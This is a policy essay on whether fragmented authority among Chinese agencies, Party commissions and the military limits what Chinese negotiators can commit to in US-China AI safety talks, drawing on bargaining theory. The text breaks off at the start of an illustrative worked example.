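# Is divided authority in China's AI negotiations a real constraint or a bargaining tactic?

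## Who holds authority over AI in China, and what the talks with Washington are

China and the United States build nearly all of the world's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023 their governments have held occasional official talks about the risks. So far these have produced only a few sentences from the leaders about human control, a dialogue, and a planned channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. One explanation is that no single Chinese body has authority over frontier models, military AI and foreign negotiation at once. Some analysts think this prevents Chinese negotiators from making or keeping AI commitments, even ones the leadership might accept (the constraint reading). Others think Beijing could give its negotiators the authority, but uses its divided bureaucracy to avoid commitments it does not want (the tactical reading).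 Both could be partly right if the limits bind the negotiators and the leadership chooses to keep them.

Judging whether divided authority is a real constraint or a bargaining tactic requires knowing who does what in the Chinese system. Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* gives one of the fuller accounts for outsiders, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* offers another. Both appeared after the May 2026 summit in Beijing between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Sheehan warns that turf wars inside the system are very hard to understand from outside, and that parts of his account are therefore "(informed) speculation". In 2023, for example, Beijing created a National Data Administration under its planning agency and gave it some of the internet regulator's power over data. The first director came from the internet regulator. The transfer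 and the appointment are on the public record, but Sheehan is guessing when he suggests that the appointment was perhaps a political compromise.

### What each body can decide

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) comes closest to being China's AI regulator. It leads the writing and enforcement of the country's binding AI rules, which cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. Developers must register their models and put them through tests before deployment, and Asia Society calls this filing system the main clearance mechanism for generative AI services. The tests originally served a political purpose, "content security", which meant keeping AI output within China's existing controls on online speech. Over roughly the past two years, according to Sheehan, the CAC and its subordinate bodies have also turned to other dangers, including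 AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of human control. The CAC can decide what a company must do before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, but it does not run industrial policy and seems to have little experience discussing technical rules with foreign officials.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, has a say over funding and large infrastructure, including the national computing network. It also leads the "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. After ChatGPT exposed an alarming gap with the United States, the top leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, though this was never announced. Sheehan has heard that an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group drawn from across the government, but cannot confirm it and does not know how well the coordination works. The best public evidence is that the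 NDRC has been listed second among the agencies signing key AI regulations since mid-2023. That is consistent with a coordinating role but hardly proves that the NDRC can overrule other agencies. The NDRC is also not mainly a technical agency. According to Asia Society, its AI work concerns data centres and industry, and it leaves the safety of frontier models to others.

The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on scientific trends and funds major national projects. It was probably the lead author of China's 2017 AI development plan, but its role in regulation has shrunk since a reorganisation in 2023. It led the early push for compulsory ethics reviews in sensitive research fields, including AI, but the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) had taken the lead by the time the final rule came out in 2025. MIIT is responsible for AI in industry. It co-signs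 the CAC's regulations, and institutes under it set standards and test and certify products.

Two ministries handle China's dealings with other countries on AI. The Foreign Ministry represents China in international AI talks and can frame broad principles, and its Department of Arms Control coordinates AI affairs within the ministry. According to Asia Society, the ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the agencies that govern AI at home. The Ministry of Commerce has stronger tools in export controls and trade measures, but higher-ranking bodies such as the NDRC can intervene when a case involves strategic technology or national security.

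The security ministries also have a role. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, enforces network-security rules on companies and investigates cybercrime. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, helps test for cyber vulnerabilities. Both have considerable expertise, but outsiders see little of how they use their influence.

None of these bodies can decide alone what frontier models may do and who checks them. Asia Society finds no Chinese institution that both specialises in evaluating frontier risks and has authority across the fields those risks affect. Authority is fragmented in the sense that Chinese ministries of equal rank cannot give one another orders, so they must bargain or get a ruling from above when a question crosses their boundaries.

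### The Party above the ministries

The ruling from above comes from the Communist Party, through commissions that set policy across several ministries. A top leader chairs each commission, and some government bodies also serve as a commission's office. The CAC is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. The Ministry of Science and Technology houses the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission, under Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang. Another vice premier, He Lifeng, handles economic relations with Washington and runs the office of the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs. Another commission oversees foreign affairs. The commissions give direction and approval but seldom write detailed rules. The ministries, the CAC and the NDRC have issued almost all of China's AI regulations.

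The Politburo Standing Committee is the Party's highest decision-making group, and its seven members include Xi, Cai and Ding. It can settle a dispute between ministries if it chooses to take one up. But responsibility for AI is split among its members, and no one below Xi oversees all of it. Cai oversees the internet regulator, while Ding oversees economic planning, public finance and science. The NDRC is formally part of Ding's portfolio, but its current head is a protégé of its former chair, He Lifeng, who is in the larger Politburo but not on the Standing Committee.

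Asia Society describes the system as fragmented by design. It says that since the 2022 Party Congress, Xi has balanced the portfolios of senior leaders and avoided placing all of AI under a single chain of command. Outsiders can hardly check this claim about his motives, but much of the dispute over whether divided authority is a constraint or a tactic depends on it. If the claim is right, Xi arranged the division and is the only person who could end it.

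### The separate military chain

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is outside this structure. It answers to the Party's Central Military Commission, not to the premier or any government ministry, under an old principle that the Party controls the army rather than the state. The Ministry of National Defence deals mainly with foreign militaries and commands no troops. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission and also leads the Party, so the military and civilian chains of command meet in him and practically nowhere lower. If a Chinese diplomat wanted to promise something about military AI, no one in the civilian government could order the PLA to carry it out.

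The PLA also has its own sources of information. Asia Society describes "rapid response groups" under the Central Military Commission's science and technology arm that watch for commercial breakthroughs and connect them to military users. The groups date from 2018 and operate in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen. The military can therefore give top leaders its view of frontier AI without going through the CAC or the NDRC.

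Official documents also tend to keep the two chains apart. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the state news agency's list of results from Xi's visit to Washington that September, includes the AI dialogue as item seven. An agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication appears in a separate paragraph after the numbered list. The layout of a press release is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the two chains being separate.

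### Leading a delegation and being able to commit anyone

Who leads a delegation is a poor guide to what the delegation can promise. The leader manages the talks, which involves settling the agenda, chairing their own side and answering for the result at home. An official speaks for an agency by stating its position with its approval, as a CAC official might when explaining what the CAC tests for. To commit an agency, an official must be able to make it act afterwards, which requires running the agency or having authority over the people who do.

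He Lifeng negotiates on AI without authority over all the bodies involved. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) calls him China's "lead person" for economic and trade affairs with the United States. He also leads the AI dialogue, opposite Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, an official's explanation of the September 2026 trade talks. Tariffs fall within his portfolio, but AI does only in part. Cai and Ding, who oversee the CAC and the Ministry of Science and Technology, both outrank him, and none of the three has authority over the PLA. He could commit those bodies only if their superiors, or Xi, had agreed beforehand. A Foreign Ministry official leading the talks would need the same permissions and would have a lower rank.

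Sheehan finds that throughout China's system, the people best placed to deal with Americans often lack real power at home, while those with power often have neither the experience nor the inclination to deal with foreigners.

### One promise, and whose consent it would need

Suppose Chinese negotiators promised that no Chinese company would release a frontier model before testing it for dangerous capabilities. The real agenda is close to this. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said in November 2026 he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. Unlike such an exchange, which binds nobody, a promise to test would require many offices to act.

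The CAC would have to write the duty into a regulation and refuse clearance to models that failed. TC260, the standards committee under it, would have to define the tests. There is something to build on. In September 2025 TC260 and the cybersecurity centre CNCERT issued the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which covers loss of control and the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and which grades risks by level. A graded list of risks is still some way from a test with a pass mark. MIIT would presumably co-sign the regulation, as it has the earlier ones, and its institutes would do some of the testing alongside places such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. (The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of such institutions, does no testing of its own.)

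Testing cyber capabilities would involve the Ministry of State Security and the Ministry of Public Security. A serious test of whether a model can break into a network depends on secret government knowledge, and the two ministries would have to share some of theirs. Asia Society sees no sign that China's technical institutes have the links with police channels needed to test models under classified conditions.

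The NDRC would have to accept that a failed test could delay products its own AI+ plan is meant to spread. It would probably also have to settle disputes between the CAC and MIIT over who tests what. The Ministry of Science and Technology would advise on which capabilities to look for next. The Foreign Ministry would want a say in the wording, as would the Ministry of Commerce, because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks. If the promise covers models that the military builds or adapts, the PLA would be involved and the Central Military Commission would have to agree. If the promise excludes those models, the American side would have to accept that it doesn't cover what may worry them most.

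How many bodies must consent depends heavily on how much the promise covers. A pledge about commercial chatbots, limited to tests the CAC already requires, might need the consent of few bodies beyond the CAC, its usual co-signatories and Cai's commission. Each further risk the pledge covers adds another body that can delay it. An instruction from Xi could in principle override all of them, but training testers would still take time. China might therefore be slow to carry out even a fully authorised promise, so observers can infer little about its intent from delay alone.

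Washington has a similar problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has the most expertise in the US government in testing frontier models, but it works through voluntary agreements with companies and cannot block a release. The American security agencies have more authority but less experience evaluating models. An American delegation facing the same request would also have to negotiate at home before it could answer.

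### The official contacts since 2023

Most public knowledge of the talks comes from readouts, the summaries each government publishes of its own meetings. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* covers the contacts up to May 2026. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists that year's summits in order, with a fourth meeting due in Miami in December. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces Xinhua's readout, which is the Chinese account of Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) gives the American account, from Bessent.

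- November 2023, San Francisco: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi reach the consensus that China later cites at the first AI talks.
- 14 May 2024, Geneva: officials hold the first government-to-government dialogue on AI and issue no joint statement.
- November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi affirm that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi agree to start a new government dialogue on AI, which the Foreign Ministry announces on 19 May.
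- 20–25 September 2026, New York and Washington: the new dialogue first meets, within the trade talks, and the two sides agree on a channel for AI incidents and a further round in November.
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Xi calls for AI to remain under human control, and Bessent reports an agreement that humans will always take part in military decisions involving AI.

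## The two readings and who holds them

After three years of official contact, AI agreements require hardly any agency in either country to act differently. The constraint reading and the tactical reading disagree about whether China would have promised more if its negotiators had had more authority. Only the constraint reading has a clear public advocate, Asia Society, which argues at length that divided authority limits what AI talks can achieve. The tactical reading mostly has to be inferred from complaints about Chinese diplomacy that don't actually call divided authority a tactic.

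### The case for a real constraint

The idea is much older than the AI talks. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied how Beijing made energy decisions, including those on offshore oil and the Three Gorges dam. They found that authority below the very top was fragmented. A large project needed the active cooperation of many ministries and provinces, so officials spent years building agreement and policy moved in small steps. This model became known as "fragmented authoritarianism".

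The dam is a good example of how little a leader's approval might settle. Deng Xiaoping favoured it in the early 1980s, and China's cabinet approved a version in principle in 1984. But Chongqing, a city upstream, wanted a higher reservoir so that larger ships could reach it, and other critics doubted the cost and the engineering. These disagreements were not staged for foreign negotiators. The government ordered a new study in 1986, and the legislature approved the project only in 1992.

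Andrew Mertha revised the model in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (2009), which compared several disputes over dams. Mertha found that the bargaining still worked in much the same way, but more people could join it, including journalists, campaigning groups and previously marginal officials. These "policy entrepreneurs" sometimes changed the outcome by changing how others saw the issue. In AI, the nearest equivalents are probably senior scientists. Asia Society mentions Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who have both signed statements with Western colleagues on red lines for AI. It considers people like them the most likely source of expertise and trust for official talks, though none has formal authority to negotiate.

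Asia Society itself argues that China has an "expertise-authority gap". The institutes that can test models cannot set national-security priorities, and the agencies with power mostly lack the skill to evaluate a frontier model. An agreement between the two leaders to cooperate on AI safety therefore produces "a channel rather than a process". Asia Society still regards mistrust and strategic competition as fundamental, and uses divided authority to explain why cooperation may fail even when the political will exists.

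Asia Society's main historical example is weaker than its argument. It says the Geneva channel of 2024 did not survive the change of US president primarily because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave a simpler explanation in the Los Angeles Times report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), published before the Beijing summit. He said he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they took a "far more laissez-faire" view and did not seem very interested. A channel staffed by technical experts might have lapsed for the same reason. However, the argument about future promises does not depend on Geneva, because a serious testing commitment would still need the consent of many agencies.

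Sheehan describes a similar mismatch between power and readiness to deal with Americans, but is more hopeful and thinks productive dialogue is possible. Sheehan expects the most important safety measures to be domestic ones that each country adopts without requiring a promise from the other. On that view, negotiators could do useful work by sharing testing methods, even with no power to commit anyone.

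There is also good evidence that Chinese agencies really disagree about AI. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of Asia Society discusses Nvidia's H200 chips, which Washington had cleared for sale to some Chinese companies. Beijing had slowed earlier purchases amid an internal debate about dependence on American technology. China's leading AI firms wanted the computing power, while security officials were suspicious of it. Lee expects shipments to show which camp is gaining ground. But this disagreement is about what Beijing should want, and a government split over chips can still authorise a negotiator once it has decided.

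### Whether Xi's centralisation removes the bottleneck

One objection is that Lieberthal and Oksenberg were describing Deng's China, and Xi has since concentrated far more power in the Party and in himself. Even before most of that happened, some scholars thought the model underrated the Party. In *Politics and Business Group Formation in China* (2012), Kjeld Erik Brødsgaard proposed the term "integrated fragmentation" to describe how China's big state companies had their own interests and influence, but the Party appointed their heads and could move them elsewhere. Lieberthal also warned in 1992 that the model came mainly from studies of economic decisions and might fit other fields less well. That matters for AI because the security services and the army are involved.

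Under Xi, the Party has also taken direct charge of policy that ministries once ran. Sheehan recounts that in 2023 it revived the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body, and moved science policy there from a government ministry. A leadership that can do this could presumably appoint one person to speak for China on AI.

Defenders of the constraint reading can reply that centralisation has moved the bottleneck to the top. Xi has handed the chair of the cyberspace commission to Cai Qi, but disputes that reach beyond Cai's field still have to wait for Xi or a small group around him, who have many other things to decide.

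Asia Society says the key question is which officials can make frontier AI "legible" to Xi. It expects warnings from the internet regulator to reach the top quickly through Cai. The planning agency may describe a model as an economic opportunity, while the army may describe the same model as a military one.

Xi's approval of a dialogue in May 2026 did not immediately settle who would speak for China. In July, Quartz (2026) reported, citing one source, that Beijing would spend the next month consulting internally about which ministries' officials to send. Such consultations would be expected if the bottleneck had moved upwards, but they are also fairly normal preparation for a meeting, and the American delegation was undecided too.

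Under such centralised rule, ministries probably could not defy Xi for long on something he cared about, but centralisation does much less to speed up matters he has not taken up. The constraint reading is therefore still plausible in a narrower form, in which negotiators lack authority by default and Xi can give it to them if he spends the time and political effort. Whether he does so depends largely on how much he cares about AI risk. Sullivan told The Times that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, believed in the need for AI cooperation and authorised it, but with a "level of urgency" that was "considerably lower than ours". Sullivan thinks their urgency has since risen.

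### The case for a tactic

The tactical reading holds that if Xi could give negotiators authority and has not done so, their lack of it is at least partly his choice. Beijing has some reasons to like the result. Chinese developers trail the best American ones, so a limit agreed now might preserve the gap. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, compares this in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* with nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating from behind. Kimmel also writes that either government might want to "talk but do nothing" in order to add an item to a thin list of summit results, look like a responsible power, or delay binding rules.

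A supporter of the tactical reading could also point to the planning agency's unannounced coordinating role, because such a coordinator can settle disputes at home without giving foreigners anyone to hold to a promise. Sheehan, who describes the role, does not draw this inference.

In one version of the tactic, Chinese negotiators would openly tell the Americans that they would like to agree but that the security ministries or the army will not allow it. This would be hand-tying, which means gaining bargaining strength by pointing to domestic limits on what one can concede.

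No Chinese official appears to have made this plea publicly about AI. After the Geneva talks, the Foreign Ministry department that led the Chinese side said it had taken "a stern stance" on American restrictions, according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. Before the Beijing summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to the newsletter aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Neither statement, as reported, blames another Chinese agency.

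The closest thing to an admission of divided authority comes from unofficial talks. In *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman 2026), R. David Edelman describes seven years of discussions between American and Chinese experts and reports hearing from Beijing that AI is moving faster than even the Chinese government can keep up with. That is an admission of limited capacity, and American officials say the same about their own government. It is not a claim that one agency is preventing another from making a deal.

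The lack of an open plea is a serious problem for this version, because a plea has to reach the other side to work. A private plea would leave no Chinese record, but the Americans would have heard it, and several of them have since talked to reporters about what went wrong. Four people who attended the Geneva talks told The Times that the Chinese side treated runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. These attendees might have left out a complaint about other ministries, or the talks might never have reached a request specific enough to need an excuse. But there is so far no evidence that Chinese negotiators are using their divided bureaucracy as an argument.

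In the other version, Beijing gives no excuse and sends people who can talk but cannot commit anyone. Rush Doshi, a China official on Biden's National Security Council, comes closest to describing this. According to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, Doshi said that Beijing sent its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency, which limited what the talks could accomplish. This second-hand paraphrase doesn't include Beijing's motive. Beijing might have wanted to limit the talks, or the foreign ministry might have been the body that normally leads them.

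The Decoder says that Doshi led the negotiations, but the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) says that Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the US delegation in Geneva. The statement doesn't include either man's view of why China sent the people it did, so neither should be counted as a supporter of either reading. It also lists the internet regulator, the planning agency and two technology-related ministries in the Chinese delegation. If Beijing sent people who could not commit, the problem must have been their rank or instructions, since the relevant agencies were not completely absent.

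Other American accounts explain the Geneva meeting without assuming a bargaining tactic. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says the two sides expected different conversations. Ryan Hass, speaking with Edelman, calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation.

Kimmel reports a more suspicious view from one "vocal camp" in Washington, without endorsing its conclusion. The camp thinks China has an incentive to give up very little and benefits from long negotiations because they delay changes to the status quo. This would give Beijing a motive to use divided authority as a tactic, but Kimmel does not say the camp thinks Beijing uses it to cause the delay, and a single, fully empowered negotiator can also stall.

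Kimmel's small survey gives some idea of how common pessimism is among people who have done this work. Seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial AI dialogues rated the chance of meaningful progress on twelve possible topics for talks. The former officials saw a better than even chance only on nuclear risk and on using new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The dialogue participants were more hopeful about nearly every topic. Kimmel found all thirteen people through professional contacts or referrals. The survey did not establish whether the pessimists blamed Chinese tactics, Chinese bureaucracy or something else.

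### What Chinese scholars say

Chinese writers have mostly discussed the talks without mentioning divisions in Beijing. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, comes closest. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) says that both countries have an "expertise-authority gap". Asia Society uses the same phrase, but Xiao means a gap between governments, which make policy and manage crises, and the companies, universities and safety groups that know the most about frontier risks. She does not say that Chinese agencies block one another or that China's negotiators cannot commit.

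Xiao recognises that both governments still need to build significant capacity, and suggests that relevant agencies start by naming emergency contact points. But when she discusses misuse by criminals and other non-state actors, she calls the main obstacles "less technical than political". She means distrust between the two countries, which new sanctions just before a meeting would make worse. She also notes that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the new dialogue. She doesn't say why, but it could reflect either disagreement at home or a wish to keep its options open.

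Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants to build on the statement about human control of nuclear weapons. According to aisafetychina, Sun suggests bringing in other nuclear powers and working out detailed methods for assessing and controlling the risks. His proposals would require the army's cooperation, but the newsletter's summary doesn't cover how Chinese negotiators would get it.

Three research assistants at Fudan University's AI governance centre in Shanghai put more of the blame on Washington. Their essay *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) points to differences in how the two countries govern AI and think about competition. It calls the chip issue the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. The essay does not discuss divided authority in Beijing, but it does note mixed signals from the Americans. Trump first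 told reporters that chip controls "didn't come up" at the summit and then that they did.

This silence is hard to interpret. Scholars at Chinese state universities have little to gain from telling foreigners that their government cannot coordinate itself, so they might keep quiet even if the constraint were severe. But Xiao was willing to criticise Beijing for lacking a public agenda. The safest conclusion is that these scholars see other problems as more important, or at least more suitable for publication, and that none has endorsed either reading.

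### Authority divided because it suits the leader

A third position accepts that negotiators lack authority and adds that Xi prefers it that way. Asia Society's phrase "fragmented by design" suggests this, and its briefing describes agencies that check one another's power. Xi benefits because rival agencies bring him competing advice and none becomes powerful enough to settle the most important questions without him. One drawback is that diplomats have to negotiate without knowing what the rest of the system will accept.

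This differs from the tactical reading in motive. Xi would be dividing authority to manage people at home, and the extra freedom to avoid foreign commitments would be a side effect. He would keep the arrangement whether or not he liked that side effect.

Asia Society also suggests in the same briefing that the division may not be deliberate. It compares AI with the early nuclear age, when governments built new institutions only after the technology had changed strategic competition. Frontier AI touches growth, security, ideology and military modernisation, so many existing agencies can claim a part of it. On this account, Beijing has not caught up yet but might create a strong evaluator of frontier models once it sees the need. Asia Society hopes that the dialogue will push China to concentrate its testing in fewer, more powerful institutions. Xi has more reason to resist that change if the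 division is deliberate.

The strong version of "by design" is doubtful for AI. Asia Society dates the careful balancing of leaders' portfolios to the Party Congress of October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Xi can hardly have been thinking about negotiations over frontier models when he chose that leadership. More likely, he divided power for other reasons, the division carried over to AI, and he has not thought it worth undoing. This weaker claim is easier to defend because it requires only that Xi knows about the problem and leaves it in place.

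### Refusal without an excuse

All the positions so far give divided authority an important role, but it may not have one. Beijing might simply object to Washington's proposals and say so. Its "stern stance" in Geneva was a public complaint about American policy. Sullivan told The Times that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". His essay *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) calls them "inherently sceptical of US risk-reduction proposals". He gives a substantive reason for the slow progress on human control of nuclear weapons: Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, and a deal with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow.

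Some Chinese scholars state their conditions just as openly. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of Fudan's AI governance centre, argues in a piece summarised by aisafetychina that China would not accept frameworks for risk assessment or technology review that Washington alone defines. She also warns against using AI security to justify restricting civilian AI, open-source models or the movement of researchers. A government with these objections can reject a proposal without pretending that another ministry blocked it.

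The stated reasons may still not be the whole truth. Sullivan accepts that Chinese leaders were less preoccupied than Americans with artificial general intelligence (AI that could do any intellectual task a human can), and so found talk of losing control of it rather abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, is more sceptical. He told The Times that China's lag was not a deliberate strategy, and doubted its claims to be uninterested in such systems and unaware of their risks. If he is right, Beijing did use a pretext in Geneva, but it claimed a lack of interest rather than a lack of authority.

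Open refusal probably explains the disappointing exchange in Geneva better than either reading does, but it is less helpful on subjects where China says it is willing to cooperate. Cai favours reciprocal exchanges on safety incidents, methods for evaluating models and "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. If Beijing shares her view and such exchanges still don't happen, there must be some reason other than an objection to the substance why officials did not carry out a policy their government appeared to accept.

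### Washington's authority is divided too

Chinese negotiators could fairly reply that the Americans have much the same problem. Asia Society finds that no US agency combines model testing, national-security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and political approval. Treasury leads the dialogue because Bessent runs the trade talks and has the president's trust. But Treasury has not traditionally been important in AI, and his small staff will struggle to coordinate the other agencies. The national cyber director has tried to take the lead on frontier models, although that office mostly protects networks. The Energy Department has the longest record of classified testing. Its nuclear-security arm has been testing since April 2024 whether Anthropic's models could help with nuclear and radiological weapons.

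In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations while they implemented a new executive order. The order asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to some models before release.

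The comparison weakens any argument that infers bad faith directly from divided authority. Two very different political systems have ended up with the same gap, which suggests that AI's spread across so many fields is an important cause. The similarity also makes "fragmented by design" less necessary as an explanation, since Washington's confusion arose without Xi's habits. And if neither delegation can commit its own agencies, the failure to reach an agreement is weak evidence of China's intentions in particular.

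Divided governments can still act quickly when one agency has the necessary power. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, without needing a settled national system for evaluating AI. A ban may need only one agency with the legal power to impose it, while regular joint testing needs many agencies to cooperate for years. China may be similar, in which case a sudden order from Beijing would not prove that its negotiators could have promised sustained cooperation.

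Asia Society notes that the United States replaces many senior officials when a new president arrives. Xi has been in charge throughout the AI talks, so turnover explains less of the delay on the Chinese side. Disputes within the American government are also much more public. Chinese diplomats can read in the newspapers who lost a job or which agency wants control, and judge whether an American negotiator's problem at home is real. Americans know far less about the equivalent disputes in Beijing.

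## How a real constraint could be told apart from a pretext

A negotiator who blames another ministry gains from being believed, whether or not the claim is true, because the other side may then ask for less. According to Clark, Duchesne and Meunier (2000) in *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations*, listeners therefore discount such claims, so negotiators put their effort into showing that they couldn't concede even if they wanted to. A delegation that arrives without authority and offers no excuse could also be either constrained or bargaining. Telling a real constraint from a tactic therefore depends mostly on what Beijing does, both at home and abroad.

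### Why weakness can be worth having

The classic account is the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). It argues that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. Calling $16,000 the limit achieves little. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with someone else and forfeit $5,000 for paying any more. The limit is then true, and a true limit is easier to prove than a false one. An agent has the same advantage if the board has authorised only $16,000 and cannot meet again for months.

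A buyer's bet that commits him to a price works as a bargaining tactic only if the seller can see the bet and cannot undo it. A seller who finds the other party to the bet can offer that person a little money to cancel it. Similarly, if Chinese negotiators blamed a security ministry for holding them back, the Americans could ask to meet its officials. A refusal would be only weak evidence of a pretext, because security ministries tend to avoid foreigners anyway.

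Schelling also describes union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks until the leaders could not accept less than $2 even if they wanted to. The leaders created the limit on purpose but can no longer prevent a strike. A limit can therefore be both a tactic and a real constraint. Schelling adds that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using such a tactic deliberately, by instinct or by accident.

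*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) built this idea into a model of diplomacy as a "two-level game", in which negotiators bargain with foreigners at one table and with their own side at another, and need agreement at both. Putnam calls consent at home "ratification", but it doesn't require a vote or a democracy. Government agencies can withhold it, and in 1930 Japan's military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty. The win-set is the range of agreements that the people whose consent is needed would accept. A deal is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. But a negotiator with a large win-set is also easier to press into concessions.

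Putnam doubts that dictatorships can exploit this well, because their diplomats are less able to claim credibly that pressure at home rules out a deal. This is a problem for the version of the tactical reading in which Beijing says its ministries are blocking an agreement, since Americans who think Xi can order anything would not be persuaded. Sending negotiators who cannot commit does not depend on such an excuse. Putnam notes that, in pure haggling over who gets what, a country might do better with a "mere clerk" as its chief negotiator, and that diplomats are therefore rational to refuse to negotiate with counterparts of lower rank.

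Theorists disagree about how often a limit at home helps a negotiator. Clark and colleagues argue that the European Union's unusual institutions explain its frequent success in trade talks with Washington, a partner of similar economic weight. Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, points out that a small win-set (the range of deals that could be ratified at home) can exclude good outcomes as well as bad ones, although in his model the need for ratification usually helps the negotiator. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* finds that when both sides face limits, the side with the much tighter limit gets a better deal, but the opposite can happen when information is incomplete. Washington's authority over AI is also divided, and neither government knows the other's limits well, so Beijing could hardly count on an advantage from its divided authority.

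Leaders may not want tight domestic limits on what they can negotiate. *Why the European Union Strengthens the State* (Moravcsik 1994) develops an argument from Moravcsik's introduction to *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (Evans, Jacobson and Putnam 1993), a book on how domestic and international politics interact. It argues that leaders usually care more about their position at home than about a slightly better bargain abroad. They therefore tend to "cut slack", which means using international negotiations to loosen the limits that domestic groups place on them. Moravcsik expects this mainly where leaders care more about the gains from cooperation than about how those gains are shared. His evidence comes from four decisions in the history of the European Community, so it applies to Beijing only by analogy. But it suggests that a leader who wanted an AI agreement would look for ways around reluctant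 ministries.

Hand-tying is a way to get a better deal, but some negotiators want no deal at all. *False Negotiations*, by Glozman, Corren and Yaniv, studies parties that keep talks alive but stall until some outside change improves their position. A country that trails in AI and expects to catch up could have this motive. It could use divided authority to slow the talks without ever mentioning the division.

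### Breaking a promise and being unable to keep it

Putnam distinguishes "voluntary defection", in which a government breaks an agreement because it expects to do better that way, from "involuntary defection", in which the negotiator cannot deliver because people at home refuse. Japan's prime minister Eisaku Sato, for example, promised President Nixon a textile deal that he was unable to deliver. Putnam warns that outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart, since a negotiator who has chosen to break a promise has good reason to blame someone else.

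The other side also has a reason to mislead. If it pretends to doubt that its counterpart will deliver, it can demand more in return for taking the risk. American officials who say that Chinese negotiators can't commit anyone may well be right, but their bargaining position gives them some reason to say so.

Even friendly governments are bad at judging one another's limits. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, the West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed, with apparent reluctance, to stimulate his country's economy. Only his closest advisers knew that he wanted the policy and was using foreign pressure to overcome opposition at home. Most American officials did not understand this. Putnam finds that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in the other countries, although these were allied democracies with a free press.

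President Jimmy Carter, however, did prove a real constraint at Bonn. The other leaders wanted him to lift controls on American oil prices, but Congress opposed lifting them. Before the summit Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to see Schmidt, and he later explained his political problems to Schmidt at length himself. He convinced Schmidt that he could not lift the controls immediately but could do so by 1981, and he kept to that timetable. Chinese negotiators with a real constraint could similarly bring an official from the ministry that objects and say what it would accept, and by when. Negotiators using the ministry as a pretext would probably avoid being so specific.

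### A worked example

Suppose the two governments are negotiating over the testing of frontier models. On a scale of commitment, 0 means no promise and 10 means opening every laboratory to inspectors. Washington wants 6 but would take 4 rather than nothing. All numbers here and below are illustrative.

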